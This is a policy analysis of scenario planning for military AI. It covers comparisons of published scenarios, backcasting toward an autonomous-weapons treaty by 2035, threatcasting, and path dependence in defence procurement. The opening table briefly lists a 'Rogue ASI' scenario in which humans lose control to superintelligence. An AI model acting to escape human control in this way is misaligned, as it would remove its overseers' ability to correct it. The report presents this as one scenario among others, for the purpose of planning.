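| | Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | High risk of war | Recommended only | Operators keep control | Two or more rivals |
| | Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One actor dominates | Recommended only | One group keeps control | One state or company |
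| | Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Overtaken by AI | Recommended only | Lost | Nobody, in the end |
| Shanahan, 2035 | Revolution | AI throughout US forces | China deterred | US reviews work well | People set limits | Pentagon and companies |
| | Regression | Unreliable in combat | US loses to China | US reviews stall | Staff trust AI too much | Companies wary of Pentagon |
| | Evolution | Gradual improvement | US defeats China | Not stated | People command, AI assists | Pentagon and companies |
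| UK Ministry of Defence, 2040 | Common features | AI central to decisions | Growing rivalry | Informal deals replace treaties | Retreats as AI improves | States and large companies |

Rivalry with weak rules is the most common combination. A Modern Utopia is the only world in which the great powers clearly get on, and the only one in which rules keep states from weaponising new technology. The invented ministry's experts made the same connection when they ruled out scenarios that combine binding rules with hostile blocs.

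Few of these worlds combine rivalry with strong rules, and in none do hostile powers accept binding limits on autonomous weapons and keep to them. Fragmented Fault Lines has rivals and new rules, but the rules fail to stop the weapons. In Diplomacy, rivals accept real limits, but these apply to commercial releases.

National restraint without a treaty is just as hard to find. States in Waiting for Godot build few new weapons, but mainly because they have little use for them. Revolution comes closest, with American reviews and limits set by people, but the reviews mainly make officials comfortable with using the weapons. In Regression, similar reviews contribute to defeat. No government in the table requires an officer to approve each strike while its rivals do not. In the ministry's example, clustering nearly hid this same future.

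Most of the table also omits human control over strikes, the central question in the CCW talks, and no world includes a CCW protocol that states have adopted, rejected or abandoned. States that import autonomous drones mostly have minor roles. A defence ministry outside the great powers would have to add all of this itself.

### Whether recurrence is evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence treats recurrence across its five worlds as a sign of reliability and advises force planners to act on features that appear in all of them. This makes sense when the feature recurs despite differences between the worlds. If autonomous weapons spread in both cooperative and fragmented worlds, planners can prepare for them without first predicting diplomacy. But recurrence cannot test an assumption that all the worlds share. In the invented ministry's eight bundles, for example, hostile blocs never coexist with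 a treaty, and the only reason is that the experts ruled out that combination.

Agreement between separate exercises is weaker evidence because their authors are not independent. The UK ministry thanks NATO and defence bodies from nine other countries, including the United States, Canada and Singapore, but none from Russia or China. A Singaporean defence ministry official also gave the closing remarks at the RSIS conference. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Özcan and colleagues' scenarios as similar work, but those scenarios appeared four months after the Ottawa workshop, so the citation suggests that both groups had read the same sources more than that one copied the other.

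The exercises' purposes also make rivalry more likely to appear in them. Shanahan was writing about how American forces could win a war against a major power, so he starts from a hostile China. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were looking for neglected dangers.

UNIDIR's worlds are probably the most independent of the group, because the experts rated climate, trade and health as well as security, and no single author decided which outcomes went together. Four of the five worlds still have tense or hostile relations between states, and three have more weaponisation. However, more than half of the experts came from the UN's Western group. The agreement among the exercises is therefore stronger evidence that people in mostly Western security institutions expect rivalry to keep rules weak than that it will, for which the evidence is modest. The votes and CCW decisions of 2025 and 2026 are a better guide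 to the next few years than the exercises are.

### What the progress of 2026 has overtaken

The Plateau, in which AI agents still struggle with long tasks in late 2026, has become outdated fastest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects and found that the best one matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. By November 2026 a new model had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Progress could still level off later, so a planner might keep the scenario and change its dates.

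The deal in Diplomacy has a related problem, because it bans open-source models only if their training took more than 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than a tenth of that. The ban would not cover open models as capable as those, so the two presidents would need to limit what models can do instead.

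Some of what Cass-Beggs and da Mota expected in 2030 has arrived early. In their Precarious Precipice scenario, agents complete tasks lasting several hours or days in fields such as coding. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed unaided 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. One version of the AI Stall scenario is out of date. A summary table puts AI in 2030 at about its 2025 level, which models have already passed, while the narrative starts from 2026.

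Shanahan expected mostly single-purpose AI for several years, but general-purpose agents have made that forecast outdated. His argument that militaries will change slowly holds up better because it rests mainly on limits in budgets, procurement and training, which better models don't fix by themselves.

The UK ministry's judgement that superintelligence is unlikely by 2040 now looks doubtful, though no event has disproved it. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even planners who think this estimate is far too high should include superintelligence in at least one main scenario for 2040.

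UNIDIR's worlds have not dated in this way because they don't specify how capable AI is, so a team that borrows them has to decide that for itself. War and Peace, for instance, would be a very different world if innovation stalled after superintelligence arrived instead of before.

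## Working back from a chosen future

Few published scenarios for military AI describe the decisions that would lead to them. A ministry that has chosen a future to aim for or avoid can use backcasting to work out who would need to act and by when.

### From energy planning to weapons

In the mid-1970s, energy planners usually projected past growth in demand forward and concluded that they would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, objected that future demand depends largely on present policy. He proposed describing a desirable energy future and then working out which policies could lead to it. He called this "backward-looking analysis", and John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, introduced the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) traces the method's later spread to fields such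 as water, transport, food and cities, and counts 753 papers on it from 1973 to 2022.

Weapons planners face a problem like the one Lovins saw, because a forecast that rivals will field autonomous weapons can help bring that about.

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting suits a problem when it is complex, it requires major change, existing trends are part of it, the people causing it do harm that falls on others, and there is enough time to develop real alternatives. Autonomous weapons meet the first four conditions fairly well, but the time is short. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years. *Backcasting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) recommends at least eight to ten years, and more for socio-economic change. A backcast from 2035 covers about nine years, which is close to that minimum. That is enough time to negotiate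 a treaty, but perhaps not to change the relations between great powers that a treaty may require.

Some goals don't need a backcast. In a version of the method that Kishita and colleagues describe, the team first checks whether it could reach the goal without structural change, and uses ordinary planning if so. A ministry that wants its own officers to approve each strike can probably use ordinary planning, but one that wants a treaty among rivals can't.

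### Futures to reach and futures to avoid

Robinson defined backcasting as a way to work out how to reach a desirable future, but he also saw that it could help people avoid an undesirable one. The procedure is similar for both purposes, but the results mean different things.

To avoid a feared future, defenders have to block at least one necessary step on every route to it, whereas a wanted future needs only one route on which every necessary step succeeds. In the invented ministry's worst world, hostile blocs have no rules and nobody can stop a weapon after launch. Just before that point, armed forces must have such weapons in service and commanders must have permission to use them. The ministry can prevent this outcome in its own forces by refusing its commanders permission, but that doesn't stop a rival's forces, so it also has to look for obstacles to the weapons' production or sale.

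Brown (2021), in *Thinking Like a Futurist*, argues that starting from a feared future raises questions that other methods miss, because most of them look for a path to something better. That is a good reason to work back from both feared and desired futures. A ministry that works back only from a treaty may never ask how its own weapons could start a war. If it considers only threats, it may avoid one bad future and end up in another.

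### The procedure

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises teams to explore a range of futures before choosing one. Otherwise, the future they choose may be little more than an extension of the present.

The team then describes the end state in terms that an outsider could check. For example, on 31 December 2035 a treaty is in force, the United States, China and Russia are parties, and each party's published rules require an officer to approve each strike. "Strong international norms" would be too vague. The description names the three countries because a treaty can enter into force without them.

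Next, the team lists what must already be true shortly before the end state. A treaty cannot be in force until enough states have ratified it, and they cannot ratify it until they have agreed on a text. A public campaign may help, but the treaty could come about without one, so the team leaves it off the list. The team then asks what must be true before each item on the list, and continues until it reaches something that is already true or that somebody could start now.

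Each step needs an actor and a latest date. If L(i) is the latest date for completing step i, and t(j) is the time that a later step j takes, then:

L(i) = the earliest value of L(j) − t(j), over all the steps j that must wait for step i

The slack in a step is L(i) minus the earliest date the actor could realistically complete it. If a step with no slack is late, it delays the whole route. Negative slack means the route has already failed. Project managers use the same arithmetic to schedule construction work.

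Unlike builders, defence planners have opponents who may want the plan to fail. In the foreword to *Alternate cybersecurity futures* (Watts, Jensen and colleagues, 2019), the retired US Army general Edward Cardon recommends working back from future scenarios and setting decision points along the way. He expects rivals to respond to each action, and their opponents to respond in turn. Planners should therefore mark every step that depends on a rival and write down why the rival would cooperate. If nobody can think of a reason, the plan should not rely on that step.

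The team also needs to look for a second route that avoids the most doubtful step. It can then work forwards from the present to see whether the steps still seem plausible in that order. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* describes a project by the futures researcher Hines that included such a check. The client already had scenarios for 2090, but they were too distant for planning, so his team worked back from them to 2060 and then to 2035. It then forecast from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results. A defence ministry could similarly work back from UNIDIR's worlds for 2045 to produce versions for 2035.

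### Threatcasting

Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point jointly developed threatcasting, a military method that works back from threats ten years ahead. Vanatta and Johnson (2018) explain in *Threatcasting* that ten years is longer than most political terms and current projects, so participants have less reason to defend what they are working on. It is also near enough to keep the stories from becoming pure science fiction.

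The method has four phases. In the first, participants watch short talks by experts, then split into groups of three or four and list the main points. In the second phase, called futurecasting, each group rolls a 20-sided die to choose points from the talks and combines them into a story about a particular person facing a threat. The group also tells the story from the attacker's side, including the technology, training and support the attacker would need.

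In the third phase, the backcast, each group works back from the threat and places "gates" and "flags" along the way. Gates are actions defenders could take to disrupt the threat, reduce the damage or recover from it. Flags are events outside their control that indicate the threat is approaching. Groups usually go through the second and third phases three or four times, rolling the die again each time. In the last phase, the organisers look for patterns across all the stories and write a report with recommended actions. They sometimes add a short graphic novel for senior officers who are unlikely to read the report.

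Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues (2017), in *The New Dogs of War*, describe an exercise on the use of AI as a weapon. In May 2017, 47 people from the armed forces, government, companies and universities met in Arizona for two days and produced 22 threat futures for 2027. Four researchers then analysed the material separately for 30 days, so that no dominant personality could steer the others, before agreeing on three main threats:

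- Attackers use AI to watch people, find damaging information and blackmail them.
- Developers make AI weapons in places that look like ordinary software companies.
- Careless use of AI destabilises countries through job losses and a collapse of trust.

The second threat is the most relevant to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can find a munitions factory by its buildings and materials, but programmers writing software for a weapon may look the same from outside as programmers writing a game.

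In one group's story, an American technology billionaire moves his research team to a university in a small, rich Middle Eastern country to develop AI for electricity grids. In 2027 the host government secretly uses the AI to direct a robot army against a neighbour's infrastructure. The group's gates were to identify civilian AI research that could serve as a weapon, to secure critical infrastructure and give it backups, and to keep AI research open instead of under one country's control. Its flags included strong market demand for AI and private companies that could match states in space and cyber operations.

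The flags are too vague to give much warning. Market demand for AI has grown enormously since 2017, but it would also have grown in many futures without a robot army. A useful flag needs a threshold and a date, such as a named type of weapon entering service in three countries by 2029. Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking later whether flags appeared when the group expected them. With 2027 about to begin, a researcher could try this for all 22 futures, though flags this vague would leave much room for argument.

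The recommended actions have a similar weakness. Johnson and colleagues sort them by who should act (universities, industry, non-profit organisations, individuals and government) but give no deadlines. They list switches that let a company temporarily disable its AI alongside an international body to prevent the weaponisation of AI, though a company can install a switch by itself and the body would need the cooperation of rival states. They also call it "imperative that America is the leader" in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the group's gate of open research that no country controls.

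Threatcasting seems good at making officers imagine unfamiliar dangers. It is less clear how well it identifies the right ones, partly because the main accounts come from people who developed the method or trained with its developers.

### Adding history to a backcast

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions, tried a different approach at a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. They invited 12 people, including business leaders, technologists, policy experts and two former members of Congress. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes it as a pilot. The workshop covered AI in society, not military AI, but its design would also suit arms control.

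The organisers supplied two desirable futures for 2045. In Rising Choir, people use an AI tool to make decisions through direct democracy, and robots do most daily work. In The Singularis, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them. One group worked on each future. Participants imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how the world got there, and a professional journalist interviewed each group's spokesperson about the book.

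Historians presented three cases, and the groups then revised their routes. The first covered machines that replaced workers during industrialisation. The second covered technologies such as electricity, which took decades to raise productivity and set off stock market bubbles in the meantime. The third covered the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Many participants concluded that AI would probably concentrate economic power and that governments lacked the expertise to regulate it. They wanted more flexible regulation and more cooperation between countries, and some thought governments might eventually have to treat AI services as essential utilities. One case was about monopolies, which may have influenced these conclusions, but the Rising Choir group had already raised the dominance of large technology companies that morning.

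Lempert and colleagues found that the groups mostly criticised the scenarios in the morning and took a broader view in the afternoon. They think the historical cases helped, which may be true, but the afternoon was also the participants' second attempt at the same task, and no group worked without the cases for comparison. The organisers did not formally evaluate the workshop and recommend that future workshops include surveys and comparison groups. They would also let participants write their own scenarios, which might have prevented much of the morning's criticism.

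The workshop produced policy themes more than a timetable. Participants answered questions about what happened from 2025 to 2030 and how later events followed, so they told the story forwards, and the published summary gives no deadlines for the steps. History could also have helped in setting deadlines, because it provides evidence of how long similar steps have taken.

### A treaty by 2035

In the invented example, the ministry works back from the world in which binding rules exist, an officer approves each strike and the great powers talk to each other. It allows two years after the treaty takes effect for armed forces to change their orders, training and equipment. It allows three years for ratification, and two years between an agreed text and signature in case supporters have to take the text from the CCW to another forum. All dates refer to the end of the year.

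| Step | Latest date | Who has to act | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | 2028 | CCW expert group | Any party can block consensus |
| Signature | 2030 | Supporting states, perhaps in a new forum | Rivals can stay out |
| Entry into force | 2033 | Governments and parliaments | Rivals can delay ratification |
| Settled practice | 2035 | Armed forces | Each side watches the other |

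Since the CCW experts have until the end of 2028 to finish drafting, the ministry does not expect a text any earlier. That is also the latest date that would meet the target, so the route has no slack. If the text arrives in 2029, signature moves to 2031, entry into force to 2034 and settled practice to 2036, a year after the target.

Three existing treaties provide a check on the durations. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines, and the Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional arms. The table shows how many months each stage took.

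| Stage | Ministry's estimate | Chemical Weapons Convention | Mine Ban Treaty | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted text to opening for signature | 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Opening for signature to entry into force | 36 | 52 | 15 | 19 |
| Total | 60 | 56 | 17 | 21 |

The ministry allows 60 months in total, longer than any of the three treaties needed, but divides the time badly. Two years between text and signature is reasonable only if states have to hold new negotiations, as they did on mines after the CCW talks ended in May 1996 without a ban. They signed a separate treaty 19 months later. The Arms Trade Treaty moved much faster. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text on 28 March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote five days later. If the assembly did the same with a finished text on autonomous weapons, the ministry could gain more than a year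 and a half.

Ratification could easily take longer than the three years allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match to the ministry's chosen world because the United States, Russia and China all joined it. None of the three has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. The convention was also the slowest of these treaties to take effect. The United States ratified it four days before it did, and Russia six months afterwards. If states signed a new treaty at the end of 2030 and it took 52 months to enter into force, as the convention did, armed forces would have only eight months to adapt after it took effect in April 2035.

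Even the full two years for settled practice looks tight. The Mine Ban Treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed ten, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. Armies can change orders faster than they can destroy chemical weapons, but they may also have to modify weapons and retrain thousands of people. The ministry could save time by requiring an officer's approval in its own forces from 2029, while other states are still signing and ratifying. That would give it several years of practice before the treaty took effect, whatever its rivals did.

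A CCW protocol would be a quicker second route because it has no signing stage. The last such protocol took three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect at the end of 2031, and practice could settle by the end of 2033, leaving two years of slack. But any CCW party could block a binding text. The slower route outside the CCW avoids that veto, but the great powers might stay out.

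All of these comparisons come from treaties that succeeded, so they make the schedule look safer than it is. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The ministry may want a similar clause naming the great powers, since its chosen future requires them to take part, but any one of them could then delay the treaty indefinitely.

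### Orderly routes and unlikely ones

A timetable with four dates can make a treaty seem more likely than it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Officials who spend a day explaining how an imagined treaty came into force may well come to see it as more likely too.

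The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, makes the related objection that backcasting belongs to a tradition of defining an ideal end state in advance. In military AI, a ministry could keep following its plan after the goal has stopped making sense. For example, a treaty that requires an officer to approve each strike might achieve little if officers came to approve whatever the software proposed.

The best defence of backcasting is that it exposes the step most likely to fail, as long as the team is honest about each one. Suppose the ministry gives a binding text by 2028 a 30 per cent chance. If each earlier step succeeds, it gives signature on time an 80 per cent chance, entry into force 70 per cent and settled practice 50 per cent. These figures are invented. The chance that the whole route succeeds is then:

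0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.084, or about 8 per cent

An official who saw only the four dates would probably have guessed much higher. The calculation also helps the ministry decide where to direct its efforts. Raising the chance of a binding text by 20 percentage points would increase the total to 14 per cent, while the same improvement would increase it to about 12 per cent for settled practice and about 11 per cent for signature or entry into force. Improving the chance of a text would therefore raise the total most, but any CCW party can block a text. A small ministry may achieve more by working on settled practice, where it can at least change what its own forces do.

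This defence does not apply to every exercise that uses the name. Neither the 2017 threatcasting report nor the account of the 2024 workshop estimates how likely each step is, so a reader can't tell which one would fail first. A team that does not want to give probabilities can still rank the steps from most to least doubtful and explain the ranking. It should do this before presenting the timetable to anyone, because people will find it harder to admit a step is doubtful once a minister has approved the route.

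## Finding the choices that are hard to reverse

Working back from a chosen future can show a ministry which step is most likely to fail, but not which mistakes it could correct later. Diplomats can hold a delayed signing conference the following year, but an army that builds its targeting around one company's software may still depend on that company decades later. Such a purchase may be a branch point, a decision or event after which some futures become much harder to reach. Economists and political scientists explain branch points through path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make later alternatives harder or less likely.

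### Path dependence, persistence and good choices

Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines the term as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower meaning. He calls a process path dependent only if each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because leaving becomes harder. His definition is more useful to planners, since almost everything depends on history in some way. The process may end in lock-in, where leaving the path would require a greater sacrifice than those on it are willing to make.

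Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one red draw, and to 3/4 after two. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads in a row with a fair coin. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another draw hardly changes the mix. The early draws largely settle the final proportions, which nobody can predict at the start.

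Keeping old equipment in service does not by itself show path dependence in this sense. An army may keep a thirty-year-old radar because running it costs less than replacing it, but that reason disappears when the radar wears out. The standard railway gauge, by contrast, has outlasted all the equipment first built for it, because new wheels have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing wheels. George Stephenson took the gauge from horse-drawn coal carts, and over half of the world's railway routes now use it.

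An analyst who suspects path dependence should ask whether a practice would continue if the equipment were replaced, and whether a different early choice would have led to a different result. If armies would have ended up with the same software whatever they had bought first, because it was simply the best, then the choice was not path dependent and their early purchases don't explain it.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

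The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process. In Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For a buyer who prefers B, the payoffs are:

- Technology A: a + s × (number of earlier adopters of A)
- Technology B: b + s × (number of earlier adopters of B)

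Here b is larger than a, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. The buyer switches to A once its payoff is higher, which happens when:

A's lead in adopters > (b − a) ÷ s

With a preference of 6 for B and a gain of 2 per adopter, any lead above 3 is enough.

Suppose armies are choosing between two drone control systems, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, equally strongly, and they buy in random order. At first each army buys the system it prefers, so each purchase is equally likely to go to either system. Once one system is four purchases ahead, every later army chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 16 purchases on average, and each system has an even chance of getting there first. An analyst who knew every army's preferences but not the buying order could predict that one system would take over, but not which one.

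The model also shows why late intervention is expensive. A government would need a subsidy of more than s × (A's lead) − (b − a) to win back an army that prefers B. This threshold is 2 when A leads by four and 34 when it leads by twenty. Arthur warns that a small late subsidy achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the dominant technology instead of restoring a balance.

Arthur's result depends on the strong assumptions that buyers cannot wait, that they ignore what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. It also assumes that the gains from adoption keep growing. If they level off, both technologies may survive. Growing gains are plausible for allies, which exchange data and train together. NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, and a member that wants to share targeting data now has an extra reason to buy something compatible.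 Rivals gain nothing from compatibility with each other, so any path dependence between them must work differently.

### Why politics locks in

Pierson takes four sources of self-reinforcement from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. He finds all four in politics. For example, a delegation will put its effort into negotiations it expects other states to take seriously, which helps make those negotiations serious.

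Pierson also argues that mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets. A company that chooses badly loses money and perhaps customers, while a defence ministry may never learn whether a rule prevented an accident. People with authority can use it to change the rules in their favour. Politicians also tend to leave office before the long-term consequences of their decisions appear. Pierson cites David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

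Some political rules are hard to change because their designers wanted them to be. A government may want to bind its successors or show others that it will keep a promise. Pierson's examples include the European Union's unanimity requirements. Rules like these protect bad agreements as well as good ones.

Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives Britain's move to metric units as an example, but he thinks such coordinated changes are rare when switching is expensive.

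### How often lock-in does harm

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis are the main critics, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They point out that many lasting choices do no harm, and that others turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. They regard path dependence as a real failure only if people could have recognised and achieved something better, which they expect to be rare.

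A payoff table that Puffert adapts from Arthur illustrates the disputed failure, in which buyers settle on the technology that would be worth less once widely adopted. Technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3. They would be equal after thirty adopters each, and after ninety B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Buyers who look only at today's payoffs all choose A, so B never gains any adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could foresee this, sell below cost at first and recover the money later.

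Puffert answers that new technologies rarely allow such foresight, but he also describes a case in which people did see the problem. British railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian estimates that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. The collieries and other private owners of the wagons held legal rights that made replacement too costly for the railways. The wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert concedes that nobody has calculated whether changing those rights earlier would have been worth the cost.

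The objection is persuasive for ordinary consumer markets but weaker for defence, where a ministry often has few suppliers and no investor can profit from founding a better arms control forum. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) accept that less is known about path dependence outside markets. Their distinction is still useful to planners, who use scenarios to recognise a poor path while people can still avoid it. Scenarios are therefore most valuable for choices that would otherwise look like mistakes nobody could have foreseen.

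### Suppliers and data systems

A 2026 dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic provides unusually good evidence of how hard it is to remove a supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February. Hegseth declared the company's product a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates from the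 appeals court's opinion.

The 180 days ended on 2 September. Nine days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was still under way. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven. It puts the delay at about two months, but *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts it at more than one month, which fits the dates better.

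The Pentagon therefore needed about seven months to remove one company's models, even with a very large budget and other suppliers ready. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two were added on 31 August. This looks more like a costly switch than lock-in. It is also an example of the coordinated jump that Pierson describes, since one order covered the whole department.

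The case is much weaker evidence about platforms such as Maven, which connect data, sensors and users, because replacing a language model inside a platform is probably easier than replacing the platform itself. The need for frequent updates also makes buyers more dependent on their suppliers. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, writing on a Red Cross blog in 2024, cites a suggestion that drones need updates every six to twelve weeks to remain effective. A buyer that falls out with its supplier could keep its drones but lose much of their value within months.

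Removing Anthropic's product also removed its two limits, whatever terms the replacements carry. Courts have disagreed about the government's action. A California judge called one of the two legal designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A victory could lift the ban, but the Pentagon would still have to choose to use Claude again.

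Smaller states have fewer options. Laughlin and Saunders (2025), in *Sprinting towards sovereignty or locked into legacy*, say that about 64 per cent of European NATO members' defence procurement from 2020 to 2024 came from the United States. That figure matches the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of the American share of their arms imports, which excludes domestic purchases, so the share of all procurement is probably lower. In Locked-In Legacy, one of the report's four futures for 2035, Europe still buys foreign systems off the shelf. The name is slightly too strong. Laughlin and Saunders also say that Europeans choose American products because they are familiar, reliable and easy to operate, so some of those purchases may simply be good ones.

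### Practice that sets the standard

Armed forces can also lower the accepted standard of human control without deciding to. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that this has happened with air defence systems, which have had automated functions for decades (*Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). In their view, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's proposals. Operators often lack all three, they argue, and armed forces have come to treat this reduced role as normal.

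One case is the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review later found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust it.

Existing practice has shaped at least one formal rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to review many new systems, but exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. Armed forces already had such weapons, but the exemption may not be path dependence, since a person often cannot react fast enough to stop an incoming missile, and any sensible rule might allow some automation for that purpose.

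Path dependence becomes the better explanation if the same standard spreads to tasks where an officer has time to think. Schwarz describes how this could happen. Once a system is common enough, she writes, people stop asking whether they should use it and ask "how can I use the system more widely".

There is little evidence on how easily armed forces can reverse such a change. A minister could tomorrow order officers to approve each strike, but the order will achieve little if they have only ten seconds to decide and have been trained to accept the software's advice. Reversing the change then requires retraining officers, redesigning software and accepting slower operations, which becomes harder as more units come to depend on the faster pace.

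### Rivals that match each other

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. When a rival responds, both sides may end up with weapons that neither would have wanted on its own, and the first side to give them up risks falling behind.

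Puffert describes a similar problem that farmers can face. Some would like to control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the insects, so these farmers can switch only if their neighbours do too.

AI companies have also relaxed their limits on military use amid a perceived international race, as Erskine and Miller (2026) describe in *Computer says, "war"*. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on weapons. Later that year Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply American defence or intelligence agencies through partners, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to design AI for weapons. The timing suggests that the companies were reacting to one another, but government demand and the prospect of large contracts could also explain the changes.

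Some historical evidence suggests that rivals can reverse matching deployments. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe, and in 1983 the United States began deploying its own in response. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range, and they had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. They were still rivals when they signed the agreement, as they had been when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

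The reversal ended in 2019, when the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of breaking it. The reversal had also depended on inspectors who could count missiles, whereas military AI can be small and easy to copy. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses small AI models at scale on modest hardware. A government could delete such a model in front of inspectors and reinstall it the next day.

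### The forum that states choose

The choice of where to negotiate can also be hard to reverse. The CCW works by consensus, and a state that values its veto there can use it to block changes to that rule. But supporters of a treaty can leave and negotiate one elsewhere. In November 2006 the CCW failed to agree on negotiations for a ban on cluster munitions. A few months later Norway started a separate process, which had produced a treaty by May 2008.

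The separate process seems to have put some pressure on the CCW, which began its own talks on cluster munitions in late 2007. By 2011 those talks had produced a weaker text that the United States supported. About fifty states opposed it, many because they had already accepted the full ban in the 2008 treaty and did not want a second, lower standard. The 2008 treaty had made a later agreement with the great powers less likely.

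This is a clear example of path dependence, but it doesn't show that the states chose badly. They gained a strong ban among willing states and gave up a weak one that might have covered more weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same trade-off.

If states leave a negotiating forum, they can take a finished text to a new one, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, but states that object to the new forum may stop participating.

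### A test for branch points

A team can test a decision by asking four questions:

- Which worlds would become unreachable, or much harder to reach?
- What would it cost to return?
- Who could pay that cost, and would they have a reason to?
- How long does the chance to choose differently last?

The third question is easy to forget. A return may be affordable in total but impossible in practice if one group would pay for it and another would benefit. This is roughly why British railways could not replace the coal wagons.

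An American export rule shows why the team should examine a decision's consequences as well as the decision itself. Gupta and Reddie write that the Commerce Department issued broad controls on AI chips and models on 15 January 2025, then announced within four months that it would rescind them. A new administration had taken office and could easily drop the rule. In December 2025 the government went further and authorised sales of advanced chips to approved customers in China. A later government could ban new sales, but it could not recall the chips already delivered.

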